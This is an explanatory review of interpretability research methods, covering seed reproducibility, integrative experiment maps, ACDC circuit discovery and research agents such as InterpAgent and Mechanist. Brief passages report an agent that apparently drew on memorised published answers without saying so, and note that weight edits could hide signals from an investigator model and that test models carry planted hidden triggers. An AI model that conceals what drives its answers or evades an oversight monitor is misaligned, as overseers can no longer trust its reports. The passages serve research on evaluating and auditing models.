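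SAEs show a similar pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that individual features can differ between SAEs trained from different random seeds, while the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. A subspace is all the activations that a group of directions can produce in combination. Different directions can describe the same subspace, just as two people can map the same flat field, one by distances north and east and the other by distances north-east and north-west. If SAE features behave like this, a single feature that a researcher names may be an artifact of the seed, and describing the group would be safer.

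Researchers can test whether a finding depends on a particular SAE by training another one on the same network with a different seed. To test whether it depends on the particular network, they must retrain the network with a different seed, which takes far more compute.

A few repetitions are only weak evidence that a finding is reliable. If a mechanism appears in five networks out of five, it could still be absent from as many as 45% of all networks trained the same way, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that figure below 5%, researchers would need to find the mechanism in 59 networks out of 59. Testing five networks is enough to expose a finding that usually fails, but not to establish one that someone will rely on for safety.

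Failures are informative if researchers record where they occur. Simon and colleagues want to state explicitly what their mathematical theory of learning cannot describe, just as physics students learn a theory's limits along with the theory. An interpretability finding could come with similar limits, such as "in models above this size, for sentences with two names", but researchers have to look for them deliberately.

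### A map of possible experiments

Fifty years after Newell's complaint about psychology, *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argued that little had changed and proposed a way to address his complaint. For a century, researchers had studied whether groups outperform the same number of people working separately, and some experiments favoured groups while others favoured individuals. The experiments differed in task, group size, rewards and much else. Nobody had recorded these differences in a common form, so nobody could tell whether two results conflicted or applied to different situations.

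Their alternative, integrative experiment design, starts with a list of everything that might reasonably vary between experiments on one question. Each item is a dimension, and every possible experiment is a point in the resulting space. Researchers run experiments at a sample of points, fit a theory to the results, and use the theory to predict results at untried points. They then run some of those experiments, correct the theory, and repeat.

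The space of possible experiments grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With only two options per dimension, 8 dimensions give 256 experiments, 20 give over a million, and 30 give over a billion. Researchers can run every experiment in a small space, but in a large one they have to sample at random or use the current theory to choose the most informative experiments.

The list of dimensions doesn't have to be right at the start. If two experiments at the same point give different results, the list is missing an important dimension. If a dimension never affects the results, researchers can drop it.

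Some existing studies come close to this design. One team took a published finding that people respond to cues they can't consciously see, and randomly varied 16 details of the experiment, such as the colour of the cue. Across nearly 5,000 small experiments, the cue had an effect only where people could see it. MIT Sloan (2026) describes a later study of cooperation as the first full demonstration. The study used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and some versions let them punish those who pay little. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 people. Depending on the features, punishment made the players as much as 43% better off or 44% worse off, so a study of a single version could have correctly reported either a large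 benefit or a large harm for that version. The team's models also predicted how well punishment would work in new experiments more accurately than human forecasters did.

### A map for one behaviour

Indirect object identification would be a good place to try this, because researchers already know many of the things that could matter. A modest space might look like this:

| Part of the experiment | Dimension | Options |
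|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Sentence template | 50 |
| Prompt | Order of the two names | 2 |
| Prompt | Distance from the names to the final word | 3 |
| Prompt | Extra mention of a name (none, Mary, John) | 3 |
| Network | Size | 4 |
| Network | Random seed | 5 |
| Network | Checkpoint | 10 |
| Method | Words changed in the counterfactual | 2 |
| Method | Score | 2 |

This gives 720,000 possible experiments. The networks alone account for 200 combinations of size, seed and checkpoint, and the original study of GPT-2 small covered one of them.

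Each experiment has to measure something that means the same thing in every network, such as the share of the preference for "Mary" that comes from heads that pass the copying test. The effect of a particular head doesn't meet this requirement. A researcher could measure the share at 2,000 random points, less than 0.3% of the space, and fit a simple rule, such as that copying heads account for most of the preference except in the smallest networks and early in training.

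The rule should then predict results that weren't used to fit it. New templates in familiar networks would be an easy test. A harder test would be to fit the rule without any experiments on the largest network, then predict their results. If the rule fails there, the researcher learns where it stops applying, which they couldn't learn from studying one network.

Spreading experiments over many conditions is also efficient. In a commentary published with the article, Joachim Vandekerckhove gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average effect. Applied to prompts, it becomes:

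squared standard error = σ²/P + τ²/k

Here P is the number of prompts, k is the number of templates, σ² is the variance between prompts with the same template, and τ² is the variance between templates. Suppose σ is 1 and τ is 0.5. With 100,000 prompts from 15 templates, the standard error is about 0.13. Almost all of it is due to the small number of templates, so adding more prompts from the same templates would barely reduce it. With 1,500 prompts from 150 templates, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

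### Objections to the map

Mehmet Necip Tunç and Duygu Uygun Tunç argue in another commentary that nobody can list all the dimensions, because infinitely many circumstances could matter to even one phenomenon. Researchers will leave out whatever they currently think is unimportant, and two teams with different lists may then find it even harder to compare results. Tunç and Uygun Tunç think single experiments are better at exposing missing factors, because researchers who test one theory have to keep looking for conditions in which it fails.

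For a neural network, this objection applies mainly to the prompts. Researchers can list the sizes, seeds and checkpoints they have, but the possible texts are unlimited. The extra mention of a name is in the table only because Wang and colleagues used their theory of the circuit to construct trick sentences. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that single studies are useful for finding dimensions, and a map built without such studies would probably be poor.

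Critics such as Vaynberg and colleagues note that two teams may both claim to measure a dimension such as "social perceptiveness" but mean different things by it, so a shared map would hide their disagreement. Interpretability has the same problem with words such as "feature" and "circuit". The copying test in the sketch helps because it defines a copying head by what a researcher can measure, although another researcher might prefer a different test.

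Vandekerckhove, who ran the study of unseen cues with colleagues, says that theory has to come first. Before people knew about germs, a doctor would have had no reason to record whether anyone washed their hands between patients. Marina Dubova, Sebastian Musslick and colleagues fear that researchers will settle on a map too early and stop inventing new kinds of experiment. This is a serious risk in interpretability, where researchers don't yet agree on the basic units. A large map drawn in 2024 would probably have used SAE features throughout.

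Others see little to fix. Kellen and colleagues point to research on human memory, where single experiments have together produced a consistent body of knowledge. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that this happens mostly in fields where few causes act at once or where researchers share standard tasks, and that even memory researchers complain about results they can't combine. Work on indirect object identification has similarly benefited from a standard task.

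The hardest objection for interpretability, raised by several commentators, is that a machine-learning model fitted to the results might predict new ones without explaining anything. In their reply, Almaatouq and colleagues put accurate prediction ahead of the feeling of understanding, and suggest that people may have to accept theories that machines produce. That may be acceptable in social science, but an interpretability researcher who used one opaque network to predict the behaviour of another would still have to explain how either one works. The theory fitted to the results must therefore describe mechanisms that a person can follow.

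### Experiments that separate rivals

Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, combine automatic choice of experiments with theories that people can read. ATLAS is a system from Google DeepMind for working out how a simulated learner makes decisions. The learner repeatedly chooses between options and receives either a reward or nothing. An experiment is a table that fixes in advance which option would pay at each step, and ATLAS has access only to the rewards and the learner's choices. It works in a cycle:

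1. Starting from two random experiments, it trains many small neural networks to imitate the learner. A penalty on the information passing through each network leaves few internal variables and few connections, so a person can read the network as a diagram of a possible mechanism.
2. It selects several networks that fit the data reasonably well. These are the rival explanations.
3. It searches for the experiment on which the rivals disagree most.
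4. It runs that experiment on the real learner, adds the result to the data, and starts again.

ATLAS measures disagreement by simulating each rival's choices and calculating, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable they are under that rival than under the others. If one rival gives a 90% chance of choosing the left option and another gives 10%, a single choice scores about 1.76. If they give 60% and 40%, it scores only 0.08. The search starts with a random table of rewards, flips one entry at a time, and keeps every change that increases the total score. It does this from 128 starting tables and picks the best result.

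The search produces experiments that look odd but make sense afterwards. To separate a medium-speed learner from a very slow one, it chose a schedule that rewarded one option for a while, then both, then the other, and withheld a single reward in the middle of an otherwise regular stretch. All ten runs of the search included this omission, because the faster learner reacts to it much more strongly.

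Éltető and colleagues tested the full system on two types of learner whose mechanisms they knew. After 100 experiments, ATLAS led to the correct diagram in all eight runs for each type. Matching that result took 1,000 random experiments. A design common in the field, in which the chances of reward drift slowly up and down, took 1,000 experiments for one type of learner and never reliably produced the correct diagram for the other.

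The comparison covered only two simple learners, both of which the small networks were known to be able to represent. Earlier studies found that choosing experiments this way can do worse than choosing them at random when all the rival theories are wrong, because the system keeps collecting data where those theories happen to predict different results. ATLAS reduces this risk by building new rivals from scratch in every cycle, but they can't include a mechanism that its networks can't express.

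The team hasn't applied ATLAS to the inside of a language model. In the two-route network, the same principle would select the right experiment. The circuit with A alone and the circuit with both components agree on every ordinary input, so ordinary inputs score zero, but they disagree when someone forces B to 1. A computer could find that intervention without any information about the two routes, as long as its list included both circuits.

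It is less clear how much time this would save. ATLAS is designed for fields where experiments are expensive, such as those on people and animals. A patching experiment on a small language model can take less than a second, but ATLAS has to train a new set of networks after every experiment. Its main attraction for interpretability is that it makes researchers come up with rival explanations and run the experiments that could rule them out.

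### Which requirements need scale?

Much of this requires only that researchers take care to count their tests, state a rival explanation, try a second counterfactual, use more templates, or keep a claim within what an experiment supports. These steps would improve a study of a single head in a single model, so small tests can meet high standards.

Random networks used for comparison need no training, but the researcher has to run the method on each one. With a hundred networks, that means a hundred quick calculations for a probe, but for an SAE on a large model it could take far more compute than the original study.

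Repeating experiments across seeds and sizes requires scale, as does building a map with hundreds of thousands of points. Almaatouq and colleagues argue that large experiments are cheaper than they look. They roughly estimate that a typical experimental paper in the social sciences costs about $100,000 in labour and $1,000 in data collection. A field that explores a hundred points through hundreds of separate papers therefore spends tens of millions of dollars. One large experiment that collected ten times as much data as all those papers combined would cost about $2 million, including labour.

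The figures would be different for neural networks, where the largest expense is often training them. But a trained network is easy to share. Once one group has trained models from several seeds and released the checkpoints, a student with a modest computer can test a single hypothesis on all the smaller ones.

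## How are interpretability experiments automated?

Even a fast interpretability experiment needs someone to choose it, read the result and decide what to try next. Researchers automate these steps in two ways. The first is a fixed pipeline, in which people specify the experiments in advance and a program repeats them for every neuron or connection in a network. The second is a research agent, a language model that chooses and runs experiments with interpretability tools and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

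Either approach can speed up small hypothesis tests. Systematic experimentation also needs a rule for which components, inputs and models to include, and most of the systems so far leave much of that choice to the user.

### Describing every neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built the classic pipeline. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, it runs three steps:

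1. Explain: GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation on each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate: a language model sees only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of other texts.
3. Score: a program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The closer the correlation is to 1, the better the description.

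Suppose a neuron responds to cars and trucks, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "vehicles". A better description would be "road vehicles". With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "vehicles" | Predicted from "road vehicles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| walked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ferry | 0 | 8 | 0 |

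The correlation is 0.73 for the first description and above 0.99 for the second. The scores differ only because a ferry appears in the texts. If no boat appeared, the two descriptions would lead to identical predictions.

More than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when the team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, checked the neuron's activity on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description.

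A high score doesn't establish what the neuron does. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron active on full stops might help later layers predict a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. A description of its inputs would be the same in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions more strictly. It checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described.

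People choose the network, the texts and the form of the description, but they don't have to make decisions about individual neurons. The pipeline is therefore systematic in one respect, because it covers every neuron and not just those a researcher happened to notice. Each test is still small, and all of them concern one network. Researchers now use similar pipelines to label SAE features. The description scores that Heap and colleagues found to be similar for trained and random networks come from a later version of this approach.

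### Removing connections one at a time

A second kind of pipeline looks for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that most circuit studies follow. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts that elicit it and a way to score it. They then decide which units to study, such as attention heads or single neurons. Finally, they run patching experiments, often for months, to remove everything the behaviour doesn't depend on. The team automated this third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery).

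ACDC works on connections. A connection is the signal that one component sends to a later one, and at the level of heads and layers of neurons, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them. The user supplies a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't elicit the behaviour, and a threshold, τ. The algorithm is short:

1. Start with every connection in place, and record the model's output probabilities on the normal prompts.
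2. Go to the component nearest the output that the algorithm hasn't yet examined.
3. Take one connection into that component and replace its signal with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the full model. If the increase is less than τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the component's other connections, then go back to step 2. Stop at the input. The remaining connections are the circuit.

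The usual measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

divergence = sum over all words of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a word in the full model and q is its probability in the reduced one. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. If replacing the signal along one connection changes this to 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002. If replacing the signal along another makes the two names equally likely, the divergence is about 0.37. With τ set at 0.01, ACDC would remove the first connection and keep the second.

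Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and has to choose a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections. All of them were in the earlier circuit, and they included all five component types the earlier researchers had described.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits without human intervention, which goes further than Conmy and colleagues' own conclusion. ACDC's results depended on its settings, and someone who doesn't already know the circuit can't tell which setting to trust. On indirect object identification, ACDC found the negative name mover heads only when the threshold was very small, and never when it used the logit difference as its score. The results also depended on the corrupted prompts. On two small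 networks built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did badly when it replaced signals with ones from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

The algorithm also has trouble with backup routes. In the two-route network, ACDC would remove whichever of A and B it tested first and keep the other, so the order of testing would determine which circuit it reported. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order mattered. Small losses can also add up, because ACDC may make thousands of removals and each only has to cause a loss smaller than τ.

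Later methods are mainly faster. ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, estimates the effects of all connections from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to small changes:

estimated effect = slope × (normal signal − corrupted signal)

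If the logit difference rises by 0.5 for each unit of a signal, and the signal differs by 2 units between the prompts, the estimated effect is 1.0. The estimate is wrong when the logit difference doesn't change linearly with the signal, for example because a later component has already reached its maximum. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections they can remove.

Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also changes the units of analysis by replacing the layers of neurons with an approximation that uses features. It then draws a graph of how those features influence each other on a single prompt. If an automated pipeline has labelled the features, a person can start reading the graph straight away. However, the graph describes the approximation, which may leave out part of what the original network does.

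All these methods produce a diagram, and people (or another program) still have to work out what its parts do. People also choose the behaviour, the prompts, the units and the threshold. ACDC tests connections systematically, but otherwise it just speeds up the kind of study that researchers used to do by hand, on one behaviour in one model. To map a behaviour across seeds, sizes and checkpoints, someone would have to write another loop that runs ACDC on each one.

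### Agents that choose the next experiment

OpenAI ended its 2023 summary with a larger ambition, that language models would form, test and revise hypotheses as a human researcher would. The same year, Sarah Schwettmann, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT built an early version, which they called an automated interpretability agent. The agent is a language model that can run a function but can't read its code. It chooses some inputs, looks at the outputs, chooses more inputs, and then describes what the function does.

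To check the descriptions, the MIT team wrote a collection of test functions called FIND. Some work on numbers, some work on text, and some imitate neurons that respond to a concept. Because the team wrote the functions, it knows the correct description of each one, which people rarely know for real neurons.

Suppose the hidden function responds to road vehicles. An agent might begin with "banana", "anger" and "bus", and see a high value only for "bus". It could then try "tram", "ferry" and "aeroplane" to find out where the category ends. The fixed pipeline from 2023 would test "ferry" only if the word appeared in its texts, whereas an agent can choose to test it because the result could refute its current hypothesis.

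An agent of this kind learns how a function's inputs relate to its outputs, but not how the function computes one from the other. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent that the MIT group presented in 2024, studies neurons inside real networks that process images. It can generate new images and edit existing ones. If a neuron is active on photographs of men in suits, MAIA can remove the tie from one photograph and check whether the activity drops. It runs the same kind of small hypothesis tests as a careful researcher, but faster, and a person still chooses which neuron to explain.

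### InterpAgent: explaining features and finding them

When an SAE has many thousands of features, choosing which one to study is a large part of the work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which automates both choosing features and explaining them. The user types a request in ordinary language, and a supervising model passes it to one of two agents, FeatureExplainer or FeatureFinder. The results of one agent can go to the other.

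FeatureExplainer starts from a feature and at least one description of it. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't. It runs all 24 through the model and scores the description on seven measures, including whether another language model can use the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature, and how far apart the activations of the two sets of prompts are. The agent then looks at where the description scored worst, writes rival descriptions and tests those, usually for no more than four or five rounds. If two quite different descriptions score about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as responding to several unrelated things.

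The original description of one feature in the language model Gemma 2 was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After one round, the agent had noticed that the texts that activated the feature were in informal French. This was an improvement because anyone relying on the first description would have expected the feature to be active on English texts about broken computers.

The overall figures are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a refined description ranked above the original:

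| Model that wrote the descriptions | Features tested | A refined description ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

Each feature had one original description and up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are about what chance would produce, and the result for GPT-4o mini is worse than chance, unless many of its runs stopped early. A fairer test would compare the final description with the original on prompts that neither had influenced.

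Small test sets add noise. In the French case, two refined descriptions had nearly the same meaning, and both mentioned informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. With the first description, the prompts that should have activated the feature did so 2.24 standard deviations more strongly than the other prompts. With the second, they did so 0.72 standard deviations less strongly. This is probably because the agent writes new prompts for each description, and 24 prompts are too few to even out the differences between them.

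FeatureFinder runs statistical tests on every feature in a layer. The user supplies groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and the agent tests whether each feature is more active on one group than on the rest. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of tests and drops features with small effects. A language model then screens the remaining features. For the Romance languages, the statistical steps produced 2,453 candidates, and the screening kept 18.

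The method also works on ordinary neurons. Leo Gao and colleagues trained a network on Python code with most of its weights fixed at zero, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. A researcher took about a day to find four neurons in the first layer that deal with quotation marks. FeatureFinder examined all 4,096 neurons in that layer, using prompts from 16 categories of Python code, and found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the two it missed is active on both single and double quotation marks, so it didn't stand out when the categories contrasted them.

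FeatureExplainer automates small hypothesis tests. FeatureFinder is closer to systematic experimentation, because it applies one rule to every feature or neuron in a layer and counts its tests. But it can find only the differences that someone has built into the groups of prompts. Neither agent has to show that a feature affects the model's output. InterpAgent can test this by steering. In one example, strengthening a Spanish feature changed the student the model invented from Michael in Iowa to Carlos in Costa Rica. By default, though, the steering test doesn't affect how descriptions are ranked.

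The cost is low enough for large surveys. Refining one description takes 13 language model calls and about three minutes. With GPT-4o mini, this costs $0.006, or roughly $6 for 1,000 features. Each refined description costs 34 times as much as one written without testing.

### Mechanist: from a topic to a tested claim

InterpAgent needs a feature or some groups of prompts. Mechanist, a system that Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe, can start from a topic. Four agents work in turn, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiments. A coordinating program passes their files from one to the next:

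1. The hypothesis agent searches the literature and proposes a behaviour to look for, a mechanism behind it, or a use for that mechanism.
2. The experiment agent chooses data, models, methods and measures. It runs a quick trial and then the full experiment.
3. The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from experiments that really took place. If the data support a conclusion, it repeats the test with other methods, data or models.
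4. The iteration agent reads these checks and a separate review by GPT-5.4. It sends a weak hypothesis back to the first agent and a weak experiment back to the second, until the result holds up or the budget runs out.

The hypothesis agent gets ideas from a graph of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work. The graph links each study to the component it examined, its setting and its method, so the agent can look for combinations that few people have tried. A second database covers 43 million papers from 26 fields, including psychology and neuroscience. When the team removed the graph, the hypotheses became less varied.

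The experiment agent has a library of 32 methods, each with working code, instructions and a list of common failures. The library includes probing, ablation, activation patching, SAEs and ACDC, so fixed pipelines have become tools that the agent uses as needed. In one case study, Mechanist searched existing descriptions of SAE features in Evo 2, a model that generates DNA, to find a feature connected with helices, a common shape in proteins. Strengthening that feature raised the predicted share of helix in the resulting proteins from 43.8% to 56.6%, while strengthening a random feature gave 43.2%.

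People set Mechanist's goal and criteria for success, and they can intervene at any stage. It can run without them, but Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend using it with a human partner to keep the results reliable. They also had experts score its attempts to reproduce 16 published findings, and it scored higher than two other systems.

### One result, from hypothesis to ablation

Mechanist's study of beliefs shows what such a system can do and where its conclusions should be treated with caution. The idea came from psychological research on how people keep track of what others believe. The 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey, but suppose a prompt states that James believes it was in Los Angeles. A language model may then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really was, or "New Jersey" when asked where James thinks it was. Mechanist's hypothesis was that the answers to these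 two questions depend on separate computations that interfere with each other.

Mechanist collected 227 facts, each with a false alternative, and wrote questions of both kinds about them. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one, so guessing would score 0.50. It focused on the Pythia and OLMo models because their developers have released checkpoints from throughout training.

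To find the heads involved, Mechanist calculated how sensitive the right answer was to each weight in the model:

importance of a weight = average of (slope of the right answer's log-probability)²

It summed these values within each attention head, ranked the heads for each kind of question, and excluded heads that also mattered for recalling plain facts. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, head 1 in layer 4 ranked first for questions about what James thinks. Three other heads ranked among the highest for questions about reality.

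Mechanist then ablated the chosen heads by setting their output to zero. The last column shows perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Pythia-1B | What James thinks | What is true in reality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.86 | 0.78 | 7.96 |
| Without the one "James thinks" head | 0.34 | 0.71 | 8.05 |
| Without the three "reality" heads | 1.00 | 0.21 | 8.23 |

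(Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as 0.83, which makes little difference.)

Mechanist had explicit criteria for success. Accuracy had to fall by at least 0.30, and by clearly more than it did when Mechanist removed random heads or random weights (20 trials of each). Accuracy on the other questions could fall by no more than 0.10, and perplexity could rise by no more than 5%. The single head met all of these criteria. Many studies by human researchers have used weaker controls.

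If removing this head only made Pythia-1B lose the information about which question was asked, its answers would be close to random and it would score about 0.50. It scores 0.34 because it usually gives the true location when the question is about James's belief, so the head seems to help the model answer with the false belief. Removing the three other heads has the opposite effect. The model then ranks the false belief above the true answer on 79% of the questions about reality.

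It is less certain that these are "belief heads", as the paper calls them. The James questions repeat the name, first in "James believes" and then in "James thinks", while the reality questions replace the second "James" with "In reality". A head that responds to repeated names, like the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small, could produce the same results without having anything to do with belief. Random heads are a poor control for this because few of them detect repetition. A better control would repeat the name without mentioning a belief. For example, the prompt could say that James's map puts the final in Los Angeles, then ask what James's map shows. If removing the head reduced accuracy as much on this prompt as on the James questions, "belief" would be the wrong label.

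Mechanist examined eight open models from three families and reported a head for attributed beliefs in all but Pythia-410M, the smallest Pythia model tested. The head's location differed in each model, and larger models had more heads for questions about reality, which were also harder to identify. Mechanist also tracked Pythia-1B through training. The ability to report James's belief appeared early, before the ability to set it aside. Removing the heads for each ability did more damage as that ability developed.

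Finally, Mechanist used the finding to improve the models' accuracy. A small probe predicted the kind of question, and Mechanist amplified the matching heads. On 149 new facts, this raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points from adding a hint to the prompt. The largest gain, 15.3 points, was in Pythia-410M, where Mechanist had failed to locate the heads cleanly. That model had the most room to improve, but the result also suggests that the intervention can work without a correct account of the mechanism.

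The study is systematic in that it covers more models and checkpoints than most papers on circuits, but the behaviour it examines was not chosen systematically. The hypothesis agent picked an idea that looked promising, as a person would, and the other agents tested it. Mechanist uses the graph of 13,000 studies as a source of ideas, but the graph could also serve as the beginning of a map of possible experiments, from which a program might sample components and behaviours by rule.

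### A design built around an expert

With Mechanist, humans only set goals and judge results. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who also led the survey, takes a different approach in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026. It proposes a system for people who know their own subject but not neural networks. The agenda contains eight research questions, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

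In the main example, a doctor using a model for medical advice asks why it recommended against surgery for a 72-year-old patient. An agent turns this question into rival hypotheses. Age may have lowered the recommendation directly, or it may have activated a more general representation of risk. To distinguish between them, the agent tests the relevant components on a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. This is the kind of test Platt recommended, because either outcome counts against one of the hypotheses.

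The agent then explains the result in medical terms. If the doctor thinks the model gives age too much weight, the agent tries several ways of changing the model, estimates the side effects of each, and presents the best one for approval. The change is permanent, and afterwards the system checks whether the problem is gone, whether the model's other abilities have suffered, and whether the model has started to use a substitute for age, such as date of birth.

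Fixing an error by changing the components that an explanation names is good evidence that the fix works, but weaker evidence that the explanation describes the mechanism correctly. Barez argues that these corrections would give the field a way it now lacks to tell whether an explanation is right, since a successful fix would show that the explanation located the right components. That claim is too strong, because Hase and colleagues' experiments on factual recall showed that finding where a model stores a fact and finding where to edit it can be different problems. The gains in Pythia-410M also suggest this.

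One of the proposed checks is also partly circular. The system includes an "investigator", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To stop the medical model from considering hair colour, the system would adjust the medical model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influenced the decision. It would then test the result by asking the investigator the same question. The answer may be "no" because the medical model has stopped using hair colour, or because the adjustment has hidden the signs the investigator relies on. The agenda's other checks, which compare the medical model's recommendations for different patients, are more useful here.

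A person in charge can still approve a bad correction. In a second example, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The system then steers the model toward jet lag, which the agenda presents as the more likely explanation. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. A doctor who approved that correction would make the model worse for every later patient with the same symptoms.

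Barez plans to test the system on models with planted faults, such as hidden triggers or deliberate biases, so that researchers know what it should find. In ordinary use, each investigation would begin when an expert doubts one of the model's answers. The system would therefore test small hypotheses about the answers experts question, but it would never investigate a mistake that looks plausible to every expert.

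## How well do research agents do, and how can anyone tell?

One way to test a research agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved and compare its answer with theirs. Haklay and colleagues did this with six circuits from published papers, including the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small and a set of 64 attention heads that Meta's LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box.

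The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It was given the circuits and had to work out what each component in them does. It looked at some initial results, wrote down three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, and repeated this until it settled on an answer. The experiments included activation patching, and the agent could write its own prompts. Claude then grouped the components by function. To score the results, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest published description. The agent got credit if the researchers had given that description to the same component.

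The agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 each time it analysed a component. Its descriptions often agreed with the published ones, though seldom completely. For comparison, the team gave Claude a fixed set of results, including patching experiments with randomly chosen counterfactual prompts, and asked it to describe the component in one go. This one-shot system did about as well as the agent.

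Either an agent gains little by choosing its own experiments, or a comparison with published answers can't detect the gain. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

### The trouble with published answers

Some published answers are doubtful. An earlier paper had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and the scoring counted such disagreements as errors. When the team tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be right for the one task it described, since the 42% comes from text of all kinds. But an agent shouldn't lose points for giving a more cautious description than the published one.

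The scoring also ignores how the agent reached its answer. In one experiment, the agent tested whether a head responds only to acts of giving by writing the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". The one-shot system could not run such a test. If both systems reach the same description, they get the same score, even though only the agent tried to refute it.

The most serious problem is that the agent may have memorised the published answers. When the team asked Claude about the indirect object identification circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their functions. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the paper. Reading the agent's work would probably not have revealed Claude's memorisation, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terms.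 Its answers still contained mistakes. Claude showed no sign of having memorised the circuit for objects in boxes, but it could guess an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone.

To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, the team mixed scrambled results into the real ones:

evidence shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Claude sees the real results when α is 0 and only scrambled ones when α is 1. On indirect object identification, both systems did much worse once α rose above 0.7, so they weren't just repeating the paper from memory. Below that level, scrambling hurt their performance little, which could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory or that it could still see the pattern. Suppose a real result gives the right name a probability of 80%. At α = 0.7, the name still gets at least 24%, and someone comparing ten prompts might notice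 that the indirect object keeps appearing.

The test also can't rule out that memory helped when the evidence was good, because an agent that remembers the answer may still abandon it when every measurement contradicts it.

### Scoring the groups without human answers

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried to score the agent's groups without using human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change what the model does. The team swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. They defined the distance between two heads as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities across the two swaps.

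In a good grouping, each head is close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here a is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The team averaged the scores over all the heads in each circuit and left out one of the six tasks.

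| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (mean) | One-shot system (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

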